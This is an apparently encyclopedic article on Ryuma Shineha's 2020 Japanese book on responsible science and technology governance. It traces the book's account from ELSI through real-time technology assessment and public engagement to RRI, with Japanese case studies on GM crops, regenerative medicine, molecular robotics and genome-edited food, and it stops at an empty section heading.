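# Ryuma Shineha's "Introduction to Responsible Science and Technology Governance" (2020)

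## What is the book, and what problem does it address?

*Sekinin aru kagaku gijutsu gabanansu gairon* (責任ある科学技術ガバナンス概論, "Introduction to Responsible Science and Technology Governance") is a Japanese-language book by the sociologist of science Ryuma Shineha, published by Nakanishiya in June 2020 (ISBN 978-4-7795-1484-5). It surveys how governments direct research, how science and the public communicate, and how society can deal with the ethical, legal and social questions that new technologies raise. In its summary in the National Diet Library catalogue, the publisher describes the book as a comprehensive account of science and society.

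The problem arises as a laboratory result becomes a technology in ordinary use. In a 2025 conference talk, *オープンアクセスと責任ある研究・イノベーション* ("Open Access and Responsible Research and Innovation"), Shineha listed questions that a new technology raises during this process: whether it is safe, whether it protects personal data, who is responsible if something goes wrong, whether someone could misuse it, whether it will produce discrimination, whether it complies with existing law, and whether society will accept it. Scientists cannot settle most of these alone. Legislators and courts decide liability, and fairness concerns everyone the technology will affect.

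"Governance" in the title refers to how all these people reach decisions. The public policy scholar Hideaki Shiroyama, in *リスクガバナンスの制度設計と運用上の課題* ("Risk Governance: Problems of Institutional Design and Operation"), defines the governance of science and technology as the system through which society as a whole makes and carries out policy on developing and using them. The system includes scientists, companies and universities as well as ministries, and Shiroyama treats each as a "detector" of benefits, risks and problems. They do not all detect the same things. Earthquake and tsunami specialists, for instance, approach a nuclear plant with different assumptions and interests from those of nuclear engineers.

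Scholars call this a difference of framing, the way a person, group or newspaper defines what an issue is about. STiPS, a training programme that Osaka and Kyoto universities run together, uses the British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops as its example. Policymakers framed the matter as one of measurable risk and tried to persuade people that the crops were safe, but the dispute continued. According to STiPS, the policymakers had failed to find out what people hoped for and feared, and what kind of world they wanted to live in.

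Shineha works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. He concentrates on emerging science and technology (萌芽的科学技術), fields whose uses and effects are still unsettled. In a July 2020 lecture, *再生医療とELSI・メディア・コミュニケーション* ("Regenerative Medicine and ELSI, Media and Communication"), he named regenerative medicine, genome editing, synthetic biology and molecular robotics among his cases.

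Three abbreviations recur in this literature. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that arise where a science or technology meets society, according to *自然科学系研究者のためのELSI解説* ("ELSI Explained for Natural Scientists") by the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a Japanese policy think tank. Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. Responsible research and innovation (RRI), prominent in European policy from about 2011, aims to steer research towards socially desirable ends while it is still under way.

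### The author and the two grants

Shineha came to the subject from biology. Born in 1982, he entered Kyoto University in April 2002 to study applied life sciences. He told the 2025 conference that he became absorbed there in Mircea Eliade, Claude Lévi-Strauss and Edward Said. In the winter of his second year he asked the Faculty of Letters about a transfer, but applications had already closed. He stayed in the life sciences, moved in 2006 to a graduate group on the life sciences and culture, and held a research fellowship in the sociology of science. He received his doctorate in life sciences from Kyoto in March 2011, according to the Science Council of Japan.

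The next month he became an assistant professor at Sokendai, a graduate university, where he designed and taught courses on science and society. He moved to Seijo University in April 2015 and taught in its department of mass communication. In April 2020, two months before the book appeared, he joined Osaka University's centre for research on ELSI. He has been at Keio University since April 2025, and Keio lists him as an associate professor in its Graduate School of Media Design.

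Most of the research behind the book thus dates from Shineha's years at Seijo, and two competitive grants paid for it. The larger came from a humanities and social sciences programme of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funder of academic research. It gave a total of about 13.2 million yen to a nine-person project on RRI that ran from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2020.

Shineha explained the project's purpose in its final report, *RRIの新展開のための理論的・実践的研究* ("Theoretical and Practical Research for a New Development of RRI"). Discussion of RRI had spread quickly since 2010, chiefly in Europe, but it remained unclear how to practise it. He noted that theorists had not settled how to evaluate RRI, how to teach it to researchers and citizens, or who bears responsibility for a future that researchers claim to have foreseen. He also raised the political concern that people might use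 the language of RRI as an alibi for dual-use research, which can serve both civilian ends and military or harmful ones.

The team divided the work into three strands:

- **Education.** Yoshimi Yashiro led work with the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine, a scientific society close to the laboratories and clinics concerned. The team organised sessions on ELSI there, built a discussion tool, and in July 2019 held a workshop in Osaka at which citizens talked about the future they wanted for regenerative medicine.
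- **Indicators.** Asako Okamura led a search for ways to measure the relationship between science and society. The group developed its measures from the bottom up, through discussion with participants, and joined an international comparison with the British-based researcher Martin Bauer.
- **Theory and politics.** Other members examined what Japanese academic societies said about matters related to RRI, and how policymakers talked about dual use.

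The book belongs to the third strand. Shineha reported that, while organizing this material, he had published a study surveying ELSI, public engagement (the two-way involvement of citizens in discussing or shaping science) and RRI. He said he had also proposed "responsible science and technology governance" as a viewpoint for addressing their unsolved problems together.

Shineha's project had produced separate articles on subjects as far apart as research indicators and workshop design. He argued that a single volume in Japanese would give the debate in Japan a common base of knowledge, and give people outside the sociology of science and science policy research somewhere to start. He made this argument to his funder after publication, so he was partly justifying money already spent.

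Japanese readers already had books on related subjects. Shiroyama had edited *科学技術ガバナンス* ("Science and Technology Governance") in 2007, and *Kagaku-Gijutsu to Seiji* ("Science and Technology and Politics", 2018) gave an overview of how politics and science affect each other. Shineha described a more specific need for a single account that followed the discussion from ELSI through technology assessment and public engagement to RRI.

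The second grant was smaller, at 2.9 million yen in direct costs between 2017 and 2019, and funded much of the empirical work. Shineha's report on it, *メディア分析による萌芽的科学技術のリアルタイム・テクノロジーアセスメントの研究* (2020) ("Research on Real-Time Technology Assessment of Emerging Science and Technology through Media Analysis"), describes a study of how three national newspapers covered genomes and regenerative medicine, together with a review of the history of technology assessment. He wrote that the book brought these results together, combining original data with existing scholarship.

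In the same report he gave the book an English title, "Responsible governance of emerging science and technology". The Japanese title doesn't include the word "emerging", which describes his case studies better than it would a general survey of science policy. Both grant reports list the book at 324 pages, while the National Diet Library's record lists 303.

### The three parts

Shineha showed an outline of the book in his July 2020 lecture, a few weeks after publication, and showed the same outline in 2025.

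Part I covers science and technology policy in Japan and abroad, and structural problems in the way institutions evaluate research. Chapter 1, which the National Diet Library lists as "The viewpoint of science and technology policy", opens with how the idea of "science and technology policy" emerged and then describes the American policy framework.

Part II, on communication between science and society, covers the history, present state and problems of science communication, the various ways people frame a technology, and the relationship between research and the media. Shineha gives genetically modified organisms as a precedent for studying these framings. The choice makes sense because the GM dispute had already shown that officials and citizens can argue about different questions under the same name.

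Part III, "From ELSI to RRI", covers the debates over ELSI, then the problem of how to grasp the broad "impact" of research, and finally RRI itself. Shineha calls RRI an "experiment", although the European Union had by then built it into its research funding.

At the start of the July lecture, Shineha set out three viewpoints on science and technology as a human activity: policy, the relations of science with society, and responsible innovation. These match the parts of the book. Beneath them he wrote a question about how to care for the future. The phrase echoes Jack Stilgoe and colleagues' 2013 definition of responsible research and innovation (RRI) as care for the future through the collective management of science and innovation in the present.

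### Japanese science policy since 1995

The book opens with policy and research evaluation, which may puzzle readers who expect a book on the ethics of technology. Shineha's 2025 talk suggests a reason, as he traced how changes in funding had altered what the state asks of researchers. Because he gave the talk five years after the book was published, it shows how he sees the setting of Part I but cannot replace the text.

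Shineha began with the 1970s and 1980s, when policy combined large national projects with a growing emphasis on basic research, and people often complained that universities were short of money. Japan's present system dates from the Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995, under which the government has drawn up a Basic Plan every five years since 1996. The plans named priority fields and favoured competitive research funding.

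That changed how laboratories were funded. The state pays general university funds to an institution every year, and the institution decides how to spend them. Direct government funds are tied to a project, a field or a policy goal. Teams apply, an agency chooses among them, and each grant ends on a fixed date. From the late 1990s Japan moved towards direct funds, and the number of separate programmes multiplied. Both of the grants behind Shineha's book were of this kind.

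Evaluation grew along with competition. Shineha describes a shift from "quality control" to "quality monitoring", with heavier demands for accountability and a larger role for the intermediary bodies between government and researchers. An agency that has picked one project over another has to show that it chose well, so it asks for reports, indicators and results.

Deciding what it should require is harder. Yamaya and Najima (2025), in *Kagaku Gijutsu Seisaku to Accountability* ("Science/Technology Policy and Accountability"), point out that policy evaluation originally took its idea from financial audit, which checks whether an organisation spent its budget properly. Proper spending does not guarantee that a programme achieved what its designers intended. To evaluate outcomes as well as accounts, evaluators need some view of which outcomes count.

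In the 2000s, "innovation" became a policy term and national universities became separate corporations. In Shineha's view, science policy then became a subordinate part of the government's economic growth strategy during the 2010s. Officials gave more weight to the social and economic impact of research, but they held what he calls a narrow view of innovation.

However, STiPS notes that the fourth Basic Plan, of 2011, had already treated science policy as a policy "for society and the public", which implies more than support for researchers or industry. The two readings are compatible if the plan's broad language had little effect on the programmes that followed, as Shineha's complaint about narrowness suggests he believes. Either way, the demand for impact connects the policy chapters to Part III, which discusses the breadth of "impact".

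The book appeared at the end of this period, before several large changes. In 2021 the Basic Law became the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Law, and the name of the five-year plan changed to match. The new law added the humanities and social sciences to the scope of innovation policy. A growing number of strategy papers accompanied the plan for individual fields, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum technology and materials, and Shineha observed that they influence funding in those fields. The government also set up a fund of 10 trillion yen.

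The 2021 change meant that scholars in Shineha's position were now subject, in their own disciplines, to a policy they had studied. Shineha had anticipated part of the difficulty. The final report on the RRI project lists a chapter by him, already in press, on how to evaluate research in the humanities and social sciences.

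## How does the book get from ELSI to responsible governance?

Shineha places real-time technology assessment (RTTA) between ELSI and public engagement. RTTA assesses a technology while the research is still under way and feeds the results back to the researchers. The sequence ends in RRI, and at each step scholars tried to fix something that existing approaches did badly. It works better as an argument than as a chronology, because citizens in Denmark were already deliberating on new technologies in the 1980s, long before anyone proposed RTTA.

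### ELSI and its critics

ELSI began with the Human Genome Project, which the United States launched in 1990 to read the whole of human DNA. The project's funders also paid for research into its ethical, legal and social implications. This research received 5% of the project's funding, according to 2025 slides on ICRweb, a Japanese training site for clinical researchers. The European Commission adopted the idea in its research programme for 1994–1998 and called it ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications". According to Takuto Enomoto's *ELSI／RRI概念を工学する* ("Engineering the Concepts of ELSI and RRI", 2025), funding agencies in both the United States and Europe steered this research from the top down.

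Much of the work consists of researchers asking questions while a technology is still in development, so that there is time to respond. Kyoko Mimura, in *「ELSI/RRI」とは* ("What Is 'ELSI/RRI'?"), gives examples: what danger or confusion a project's results could cause, whether benefits and harms would fall unevenly on different people or regions, and where someone could misuse the results.

CRDS acknowledges that laboratory scientists may often have seen ELSI as tighter regulation, because it reached them as reviews, compliance rules, training and outreach duties. CRDS wants ELSI to steer research rather than slow it down. That requires some early knowledge of what people care about. In Shineha's view, scholars had studied the ethics of genomes and stem cells at length but still lacked a way to make society's concerns visible early.

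### Assessment in real time

Technology assessment was supposed to give decision-makers some foresight. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for legislators. Such bodies face a timing problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Nobody can see a technology's harmful consequences clearly while it is young, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to control.

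Guston and Sarewitz (2002) proposed real-time technology assessment (RTTA), which starts sooner and has social scientists and policy researchers work with natural scientists and engineers from the outset. In Shineha's summary, analysts study how the media cover a field, map where its research is heading and examine how earlier technologies fared. They then use this work to list issues that society may need to discuss. The assessment itself sets out several options for the public and policymakers. Pirtle (2006), writing about American nanotechnology, thought that RTTA could be a limited first step towards more democratic science if social scientists carried it out with working nanoscientists.

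Shineha thought Guston and Sarewitz had left their proposal at the stage of an idea, especially the part they called early warning and communication. They had not shown how analysts would use media coverage to detect an issue, or how they would report the findings back to society.

A Japanese project that ran from fiscal 2007 to 2010 pointed to similar gaps. It worked out institutional options for technology assessment in Japan, and also showed how hard it is to foresee the effects of an emerging technology and how far the issues discussed in society had diverged from those on the agenda of ministries and legislators. Shineha described this history in the final report of his own RTTA project, which ran from October 2017 to March 2021. RISTEX, a unit of the Japan Science and Technology Agency that funds work on ELSI and RRI, paid for his project. In the first year, the team sent Mitsuaki Hosono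 of Gifu University to Arizona State University to interview Guston and his colleagues, and used the interviews to work out how RTTA leads to RRI.

Guston had by then moved on to anticipatory governance, which steers a technology early by exploring several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defined it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". People build that capacity through foresight, public engagement and integrating social with natural science. Guston did not present it as a complete solution. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, was sceptical of the seemingly obvious idea that people can prepare for a technology by knowing what it will bring.

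No source shows that the book discusses anticipatory governance. Shineha's outlines of the book and his reports on the two grants behind it do not use the term, and the contents list at the National Diet Library ends in chapter 1. The term is used in Japan, however. In *新たなバイオテクノロジーの社会導入* ("Introducing New Biotechnologies into Society"), Makiko Matsuo (2023) calls for anticipatory governance because biotechnology develops faster than the rules that apply to it.

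### Public engagement

The Office of Technology Assessment's second weakness, Richard Sclove argues in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, was that it never learned to cultivate or communicate the informed views of ordinary people. Some European institutions did, for example through the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of lay citizens reads about a technology, questions experts and writes its own recommendations. Universities and nonprofit organisations have run at least 16 American trials of such European methods, according to the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment for the 21st Century*.

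Engagement also makes up for a limit of RTTA. An analyst who reads newspapers learns what journalists consider important, which may not be what worries their readers. Shineha saw this limit in Japan's Science Media Centre, which began as a RISTEX project to connect researchers with the press. He judges that it conveyed experts' knowledge to journalists but did not convey to either group what the public saw as a problem.

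But asking citizens for their views does not oblige anyone to act on them. Shineha lists the legitimacy and transparency of decisions among the unsolved problems in the debate on RRI, and names the political misuse of participation as a subject for further research.

### What RRI adds

In *萌芽的科学技術に関わるELSI／RRIアセスメントのアプローチ構築* ("Building an Approach to ELSI/RRI Assessment of Emerging Science and Technology"), Shineha (2021) traces RRI to the lessons of the dispute over genetically modified organisms. RRI developed further through American nanotechnology programmes, whose planners spoke of "responsible development".

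René von Schomberg gave the most influential definition of RRI in 2011. He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other people in society respond to one another, with a view to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Desirability goes beyond risk, since a product can be safe and lawful and still not be worth public money. Go Yoshizawa's *責任ある研究・イノベーション* ("Responsible Research and Innovation", 2013) told Japanese readers that RRI concerns the purposes of research. Its subtitle was "Beyond ELSI", so the progression in Shineha's book was familiar to Japanese specialists seven years before it came out.

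Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten divided the idea into four dimensions in 2013. Anticipation means asking what is likely, plausible or possible, and considering how a technology and a society might change together. Reflexivity requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and the limits of their knowledge, and to remember that other people may frame the issue differently. Inclusion means bringing people beyond the usual stakeholders into the discussion while its framing is still open. Responsiveness means changing the direction of the research in response to what people have learned, which a consultation alone cannot guarantee.

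These dimensions help explain the phrase "care for the future". Shineha describes it as trying to understand the wide effects of research, sharing that understanding with society and continually revising the research in response. Researchers can do this without predicting the future correctly, because they expect to adjust. His 2021 paper cites the book for an account of RRI as a form of "innovation governance" built on the four dimensions, so the book evidently includes the framework.

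Meanwhile, the European Commission had described RRI very differently, in a 2012 leaflet, as six "keys": gender, science education, engagement, open access, ethics and governance. According to Owen and colleagues, whom Enomoto follows, the Commission had taken these directly from the headings of its existing science-and-society programme. In 2015, when it needed indicators, the Commission put governance on a separate level because its experts found it hard to turn into a programme of work, which left the familiar checklist of five.

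Enomoto reconciles the two descriptions by treating the keys as targets a project works on, such as gender or open access, and the dimensions as attitudes that shape how it works, such as reflexivity. Other scholars combine the two sets into nine elements of the same kind, but Enomoto objects that the sets developed independently and serve different purposes. The distinction matters in practice because a team could publish openly, draw up a gender plan and pass ethical review without asking whether its research had a worthwhile aim.

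The distinction also helps clarify a disagreement about whether RRI survives in European policy. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme for 2014–2020, had a dedicated funding line for RRI. *Assessing RRI* (2021), a book review in the Nordic Journal of Applied Ethics, states that RRI was not part of the successor programme, Horizon Europe (2021–2027). Enomoto considers it still central, because the Commission now promotes it across the programme instead of funding it separately.

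Shineha took a similar position in his 2025 talk, where he described RRI as "embedded" through open science. He said applicants must submit plans for open science, dissemination of results and gender equality, which evaluators take into account. He added that the term RRI had begun to reappear in recent work programmes. Under the regulation behind Horizon Europe, citizens should also help design research agendas. Even so, the requirements he lists mostly correspond to the Commission's keys. Evaluators can check a gender equality plan far more easily than a willingness to change course.

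### Evaluating impact

The book evidently covers this problem of evaluation. In a footnote on the criteria for assessing RRI, Enomoto refers readers to it for a detailed treatment.

In his slides *萌芽的科学技術を巡るELSI/RRI議題の洞察* ("Insight into ELSI/RRI Issues in Emerging Science and Technology"), from the month after the book's publication, Shineha (2020) explained that by wide impact he meant dealing with ELSI, advancing scholarship, taking on social problems, creating new social values and improving science education. He then asked who should discern such impacts, and how, when each field has its own context. An evaluator can count patents or citations in almost any field, but a new social value may take decades to appear, and people may disagree about whether it is an improvement.

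Shineha's RRI project drew on earlier attempts to deal with this. Some scholars had developed ways to evaluate public participation. In 2014, Fern Wickson and Anna Carew had published a rubric for RRI, adapted from cross-disciplinary research, that lists criteria and describes better and worse performance on each. Evaluators can use such a rubric to judge how a team works before its results reach society.

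Measures of activity can still mislead. The project joined an international comparison of how research institutes communicate with the public, and the subtitle of that study raises the question of whether the institutes were "building capacity for engagement or competing for visibility". A count of public events would not show which of the two an institute was doing.

### The book's proposal

In the book, Shineha proposes "responsible science and technology governance" and describes RRI as the product of trial and error by people in many countries, including Japan, who were looking for better ways to govern science. This explains why he calls RRI an experiment. It also leaves Japanese institutions free to adapt RRI.

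The proposal gives scholars in the humanities and social sciences a more active role. Shineha takes up an argument by British researchers who worked with synthetic biologists and wanted to become "co-producers of knowledge". Co-producers work beside the scientists as the research changes and remain critical of it, whereas an ethicist under the older arrangement might comment on a project whose aims the scientists had already fixed. In a 2021 paper, Shineha calls this "post-ELSI" work and expects natural scientists to reflect on their assumptions too.

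Shineha recognises that social scientists who help to shape a project must also analyse their own part in it. They may come to depend on the goodwill and funding of the people they are supposed to question, and working more closely with those people, as he recommends, increases that risk.

By 2025, Shineha described the change from ELSI to RRI as a move from "risk governance" to "innovation governance". He said that dealing with ELSI had become a precondition, and that the harder task was to debate which values society wanted to realise, then develop norms and soft law (guidelines without legal force). This goes further than his 2020 description of the book, in which he offered a viewpoint and said that working out the form of governance remained an essential task for the future.

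### Is RRI broader than ELSI?

Shineha's progression fits the usual Japanese account, in which RRI has the wider scope. CRDS (2021), in *ELSIからRRIへの展開から考える科学技術・イノベーションの変革* ("Transforming Science, Technology and Innovation through the Development from ELSI to RRI"), explains that ELSI begins with a technology and examines its effects, whereas RRI begins with the society people want and works back to the research that could help bring it about. CRDS adds that the two overlap considerably in practice.

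Enomoto argues that RRI is conceptually the narrower of the two. He starts by separating three things that people mean by "ELSI":

- the ethical, legal and social issues themselves;
- any activity that deals with those issues;
- the particular programmes that American and European agencies funded from 1990 into the 2000s.

When critics call ELSI outdated, they usually have the old funding programmes in mind. The issues have not gone away.

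He then defines RRI as work on ELSI issues, carried out with attitudes A(n₁, …, nᵢ) and centred on targets T(m₁, …, mₖ). A project must show all of the attitudes but needs to centre on at least one of the targets. In the European version, the attitudes are the four dimensions and the targets are the European Commission's five keys. Because each condition excludes some activities, RRI is a subset of work on ELSI issues. If no attitudes or targets are specified, RRI is the same as work on ELSI issues.

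Enomoto's logic is sound, but it depends on the comparison he chooses. He does not claim that RRI is narrower than the old ELSI programmes, which had attitudes and targets of their own. He also accepts that an RRI project may deal with more in practice, because the size of a project does not affect the breadth of a concept. Someone could object that RRI covers the conduct of research as well as its social effects. Enomoto replies that research today should already contain an ethical and social side, so its conduct belongs among the ELSI issues. This reply defines "ELSI" so broadly that little could fall outside it.

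He does not direct the argument at Shineha's book. If "ELSI" in Shineha's sequence refers to the historical programmes, the two accounts are compatible.

Enomoto wants a definition that works outside Europe. He cites a study by Kutoma Wakunuma and colleagues that contrasts formal, state-led RRI in the Netherlands with grassroots work in Malawi, where people set priorities around rural livelihoods. A European checklist would miss much of the Malawian work. His definition would also let evaluators count Japan's 2020 strategy for quantum technology as RRI, although the strategy mentions neither ELSI nor RRI. A definition this broad risks giving governments credit for responsible innovation they never set out to practise.

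### Responsibility and power

The word "responsible" has a longer history in Japan than RRI does. Yuko Fujigaki (2023), in *責任ある研究とイノベーションとは* ("What Is Responsible Research and Innovation?"), compared the European idea with older Japanese writing on the social responsibility of scientists, which was largely a response to the atomic bomb. The writers asked whether individual physicists had foreseen the consequences of their work and what they had intended. They held that scientists had a special duty because they understood the danger best.

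Advocates of RRI treat responsibility as collective. They assume that research can affect society in ways no scientist predicts, so other people must share in preparing for the future. Fujigaki found the older literature oppressive in one respect, because it asked individuals to take responsibility for the faults of a whole system through the way they lived. Under RRI, people try to correct the system instead. Advocates of RRI also want to bring citizens into ordinary research, whereas older writers set citizens' science against the scientific establishment.

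Fujigaki had assumed that scholars everywhere thought first of physicists when they discussed scientists' responsibility. Her work with British colleagues suggested that this tendency was peculiar to Japan. She attributes it to the atomic bombings and to the national pride that followed Hideki Yukawa's Nobel Prize in physics. In Germany the classic case is Fritz Haber and chemical weapons, and British writers also discuss the life sciences and science education. Fujigaki links RRI to conditions in Europe, where neighbouring countries disagree about nuclear power and genetically modified crops but must still live together.

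Her comparison is relevant to Shineha's admission that his project had not given the concept of responsibility enough attention. Collective responsibility spares individuals an impossible burden, but it can also leave nobody answerable when something goes wrong. Two project members had begun a philosophical study of what scientists owe society when their research has dual uses.

RRI aims to respond to citizens and other interested parties, but Shineha acknowledged that its theorists have written little about how this relates to political struggle. In Japan, he noted, national security and pressure from the United States have repeatedly swayed science policy, and a citizens' workshop has little influence over such forces.

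The project's data suggested that debates over dual use had undergone "political bleaching" (政治的漂白), a term that evokes a discussion with the politics removed. Shineha conceded that the team had not adequately explained what this bleaching implies or how it works within structures of power. He also listed the relationship between RRI and the power of markets and capital as a subject for future work. He looked to political science for help, and wrote that STS scholars had not yet properly absorbed its findings.

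## What does the approach look like when applied to emerging technologies?

The book takes its main cases from the life sciences. According to Shineha's 2020 grant report, it covers GM organisms and the ELSI debate over regenerative medicine, which uses living cells to repair the body. He had been researching both subjects since at least 2008.

### Genetically modified crops and regenerative medicine

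Britain held a national debate on GM crops called "GM Nation?". Citizens said they distrusted governments and multinational companies, and they also talked about fair trade, food distribution and globalisation (Shineha, Takeda and colleagues, 2024, *A comparative analysis of attitudes toward genome-edited food*).

For *Analysis of Japanese newspaper articles on genetic modification* (2008), Shineha, Hibino and Kato analysed about 4,000 articles published between 1984 and 2006 in the Asahi and the Yomiuri, Japan's two largest newspapers. In the late 1990s, coverage of genetic modification shifted from medical and industrial uses to food, and its tone turned from favourable to critical. In 2003, the focus shifted again, to field trials. The first shift suggests that the press may not give early warning of a dispute, because an analyst reading these papers in 1990, years before the dispute over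 food, would have found mostly favourable coverage of medicine and industry.

Japanese newspapers paid less attention to the ethics of stem cell research as the science advanced. For *Attention to Stem Cell Research in Japanese Mass Media* (2016), Shineha mapped which words appeared together in about 7,400 articles published in the Asahi, Yomiuri and Mainichi between 1994 and 2013. The fewer links a word had to other words, the more marginal it was to the coverage. After scientists produced human induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells in 2007, ethics-related words rapidly lost links, in both number and variety. Shineha called this the "peripheralization" of ELSI.

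Part of the decline is understandable, because the main ethical difficulty with embryonic stem cells had been that scientists obtain them from fertilised eggs, whereas they make iPS cells from ordinary body cells. Readers also cannot use a map of words to distinguish a serious discussion of ethics from a passing mention.

Shineha's team later examined that difference in a sample of articles on genomes and on genetic modification (GM). One person classified the passages that mentioned ethics. In the GM articles, these mentions had become a ritual, probably because the public debate had reached a stalemate. Articles on genomes prompted more real discussion, often about a specific event such as the birth of gene-edited babies in China. Shineha treated the results as preliminary and concluded that people should do this kind of classification because software handled it poorly.

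In *A Comparative Analysis of Attitudes on Communication Toward Stem Cell Research*, Shineha, Inoue and colleagues (2018) asked 2,160 members of the public what they wanted to learn about the field, and 1,115 members of the Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine what they wanted to tell the public. The scientists preferred to talk about the science itself. The public was more interested in what would happen once treatments were in use: how much they would cost, what would be done about accidents, and who would be liable.

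In his July 2020 lecture, Shineha reported that more than 70% of the public respondents viewed regenerative medicine favourably, but many disliked the idea of growing organs in embryos that combine human and animal cells. He saw this as a problem for blanket consent, under which donors agree in advance to all future uses of their cells.

He also described a compensation scheme that the regenerative medicine society had developed with the insurer Mitsui Sumitomo. The scheme partly addressed the public's concern about accidents, but Shineha thought the government should not leave such protection to voluntary effort.

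In workshops, some citizens raised the less predictable worry that they would have to work for more years if regenerative medicine gave them longer healthy lives. Shineha argued in 2021 that discussion of the technology therefore had to include public and welfare policy.

*Exploring the Contexts of ELSI and RRI in Japan* (Kawamura, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2020), a chapter Shineha co-wrote, was published in December 2020, six months after the book. It covers nanotechnology and dual-use research as well as regenerative medicine, which extends the Japanese cases beyond the life sciences.

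### The assessment project of 2020–2024

In September 2020, after the book appeared, Shineha began a project to combine these separate kinds of study into one method. The project, which RISTEX funded until March 2024, applied the book's approach to regenerative medicine, genome editing, molecular robotics, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

Shineha's final report divides the procedure into three stages. Researchers first look for issues in the press, among experts and among citizens. They then bring interested parties together to deliberate on these issues. Finally, they compare the fields to separate problems common to all from those specific to one, and use the comparison to refine the method. Throughout, they report back to the scientists concerned. The stages can overlap, since an issue can emerge and be discussed in the same workshop.

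For the press analysis, the team collected 37,009 newspaper articles on regenerative medicine, GM organisms, genomes and brain science. It then compared GM organisms, regenerative medicine and brain science across seven periods, coding a sample by hand. In all three fields, the dominant frame presented science as a useful instrument. Ethical remarks were often brief, such as a statement that debate would be needed.

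Molecular robotics received the most sustained attention. Its researchers aim to make artificial molecular systems that adapt to their surroundings, organise themselves and evolve, according to OsloMet's *Workshop on the Ethics of Molecular Robotics*. Social scientists joined them early, and Yoshizawa, van Est and colleagues (2018) had already described the collaboration in *Responsible innovation in molecular robotics in Japan*. Under the new project, the two groups met online for about an hour most weeks. The social scientists also visited laboratories and held long interviews, in which they found that roboticists disagreed about what separates life from machinery.

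The team extracted 18 frames for thinking about molecular robots from records of public dialogues. Some frames concerned science in general, while others applied only to these robots. The roboticists particularly valued the "life course" frame, which sorts issues by the stage of a robot's life. Other frames linked the robots to older disputes over genetic modification and food safety, which gave the team a way to anticipate problems with a technology that hardly anyone had used.

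The team also presented the subject at Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, on eight days over two years. Roboticists explained their work to visitors using panels and a simulator, and asked them how they would use a robot one hundred-thousandth of a millimetre in size. Between 100 and 150 people took part on each of the four days in June 2022.

Some members of the team filmed the conversations to see how they worked. Visitors could assume that the scientist knew the subject, but the scientist had to guess what each visitor knew from clues such as age and education. The team analysed when those guesses succeeded and when they caused misunderstanding. The analysis is useful to anyone planning a similar event, though it reveals more about conversation than about what the public wants from molecular robots.

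Online deliberation went less well. The team had planned to use its own platform, NutShell, but the prototype ran too slowly for frequent use, and similar services appeared during the pandemic. Interviews with young scientists suggested that a platform should verify its members' identities but let them comment anonymously. The team then tried the chat service Discord with seven of its own members and concluded that the format should make it easy for people to add a frank, personal comment when they share a science article. Because only team members took part, the trial could not show whether scientists and citizens would deliberate with each other online.

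The team compared the fields and found two concerns in all of them: how to manage high expectations, and how to build governance that adapts as a technology develops. The aspects of governance that people considered important varied by field. This supports the decision to study several technologies together, because a single list of issues would have missed those differences.

### A worked example: genome-edited food

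Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen site. Japan exempts some of the resulting foods from its rules on GM food, though providers must consult the health ministry before selling them. Shineha and colleagues surveyed 4,000 members of the public and 398 experts about these foods between February and April 2020.

Most of the public had not made up their minds. Some 61% were undecided about eating genome-edited food, and 52% about whether to trust what experts said on its safety. The two groups also had different priorities:

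| | Public | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wanted to know, or tell others, about benefits | 34.5% | 77.9% |
| Wanted to know, or tell others, about cost | 23.2% | 6.5% |
| Thought the seriousness of possible risks important for acceptance | 44.1% | 27.6% |
| Thought social need important for acceptance | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| Wanted mandatory labelling | 65.2% | 51.3% |

As the last row shows, a majority of both the public and the experts wanted compulsory labels, so the difference between them was not simply that citizens were worried and experts confident. They disagreed more about what regulation should achieve. More than half of the public wanted standards that would bring risk as close to zero as possible, while four-fifths of the experts preferred "scientifically reasonable standards".

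A questionnaire can measure only the concerns its designers have thought of. In February 2021 the project and STiPS therefore held an online workshop for 20 people on what they might eat in the near future. Before the workshop, the organisers made a discussion tool about genome-edited food, which they later published. Participants talked about the food's benefits and risks, how the government should regulate it, and whether labels would let them choose. They kept returning to whether the food was "natural", but used the word in several senses and did not agree on where naturalness ended.

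In December 2021, the team explored this in 90-minute online discussions with 12 other people, in groups of three, rather than treating it as a misunderstanding and supplying more information. Participants sent in pictures that suggested "natural" and "unnatural" vegetables to them, then explained their choices. The team concluded that people used "unnatural" to express reluctance about a technology because it was new.

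Twelve people are too few to establish that explanation, but an earlier Japanese study, reviewed in *Towards social acceptability of genome-edited plants in industrialised countries*, gives it some support. Consumers considered conventional breeding the safest of five methods, followed by mutation with chemicals or radiation. Genome editing came fourth and genetic modification last. Irradiating a plant is a substantial intervention, but breeders have done it for decades, so familiarity may matter more than the degree of interference with nature. *Exploring the landscape of public attitudes towards gene-edited foods in Japan*, which draws on a 2022 survey, also found that people generally saw the foods as somewhat unnatural, although their attitudes varied considerably.

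The results led the team to study new food technologies more broadly. With the plant scientist Nozomu Koizumi's group, it surveyed about 5,000 people on insects, plant-based meat, cultured meat, alternative dairy products and microalgae. Respondents associated insects with negative adjectives but were more likely to associate the other four with words such as "sustainable" and "moral". All five are unfamiliar as substitutes for ordinary protein, so novelty alone does not explain the dislike of insects.

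These steps served the four dimensions of RRI unevenly. The workshop asked about future diets, which helped people anticipate a technology that most of them barely knew. It included citizens, though only 20, while the list of issues was still open. The study of naturalness was reflexive because the team examined a word that experts might have dismissed and also interviewed the experts who had attended the workshop. Responsiveness is less evident, because although the social scientists changed their own research in response to what citizens said, Shineha gives no example of a plant breeder or regulator doing so.

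### The charge of "ELSIfication"

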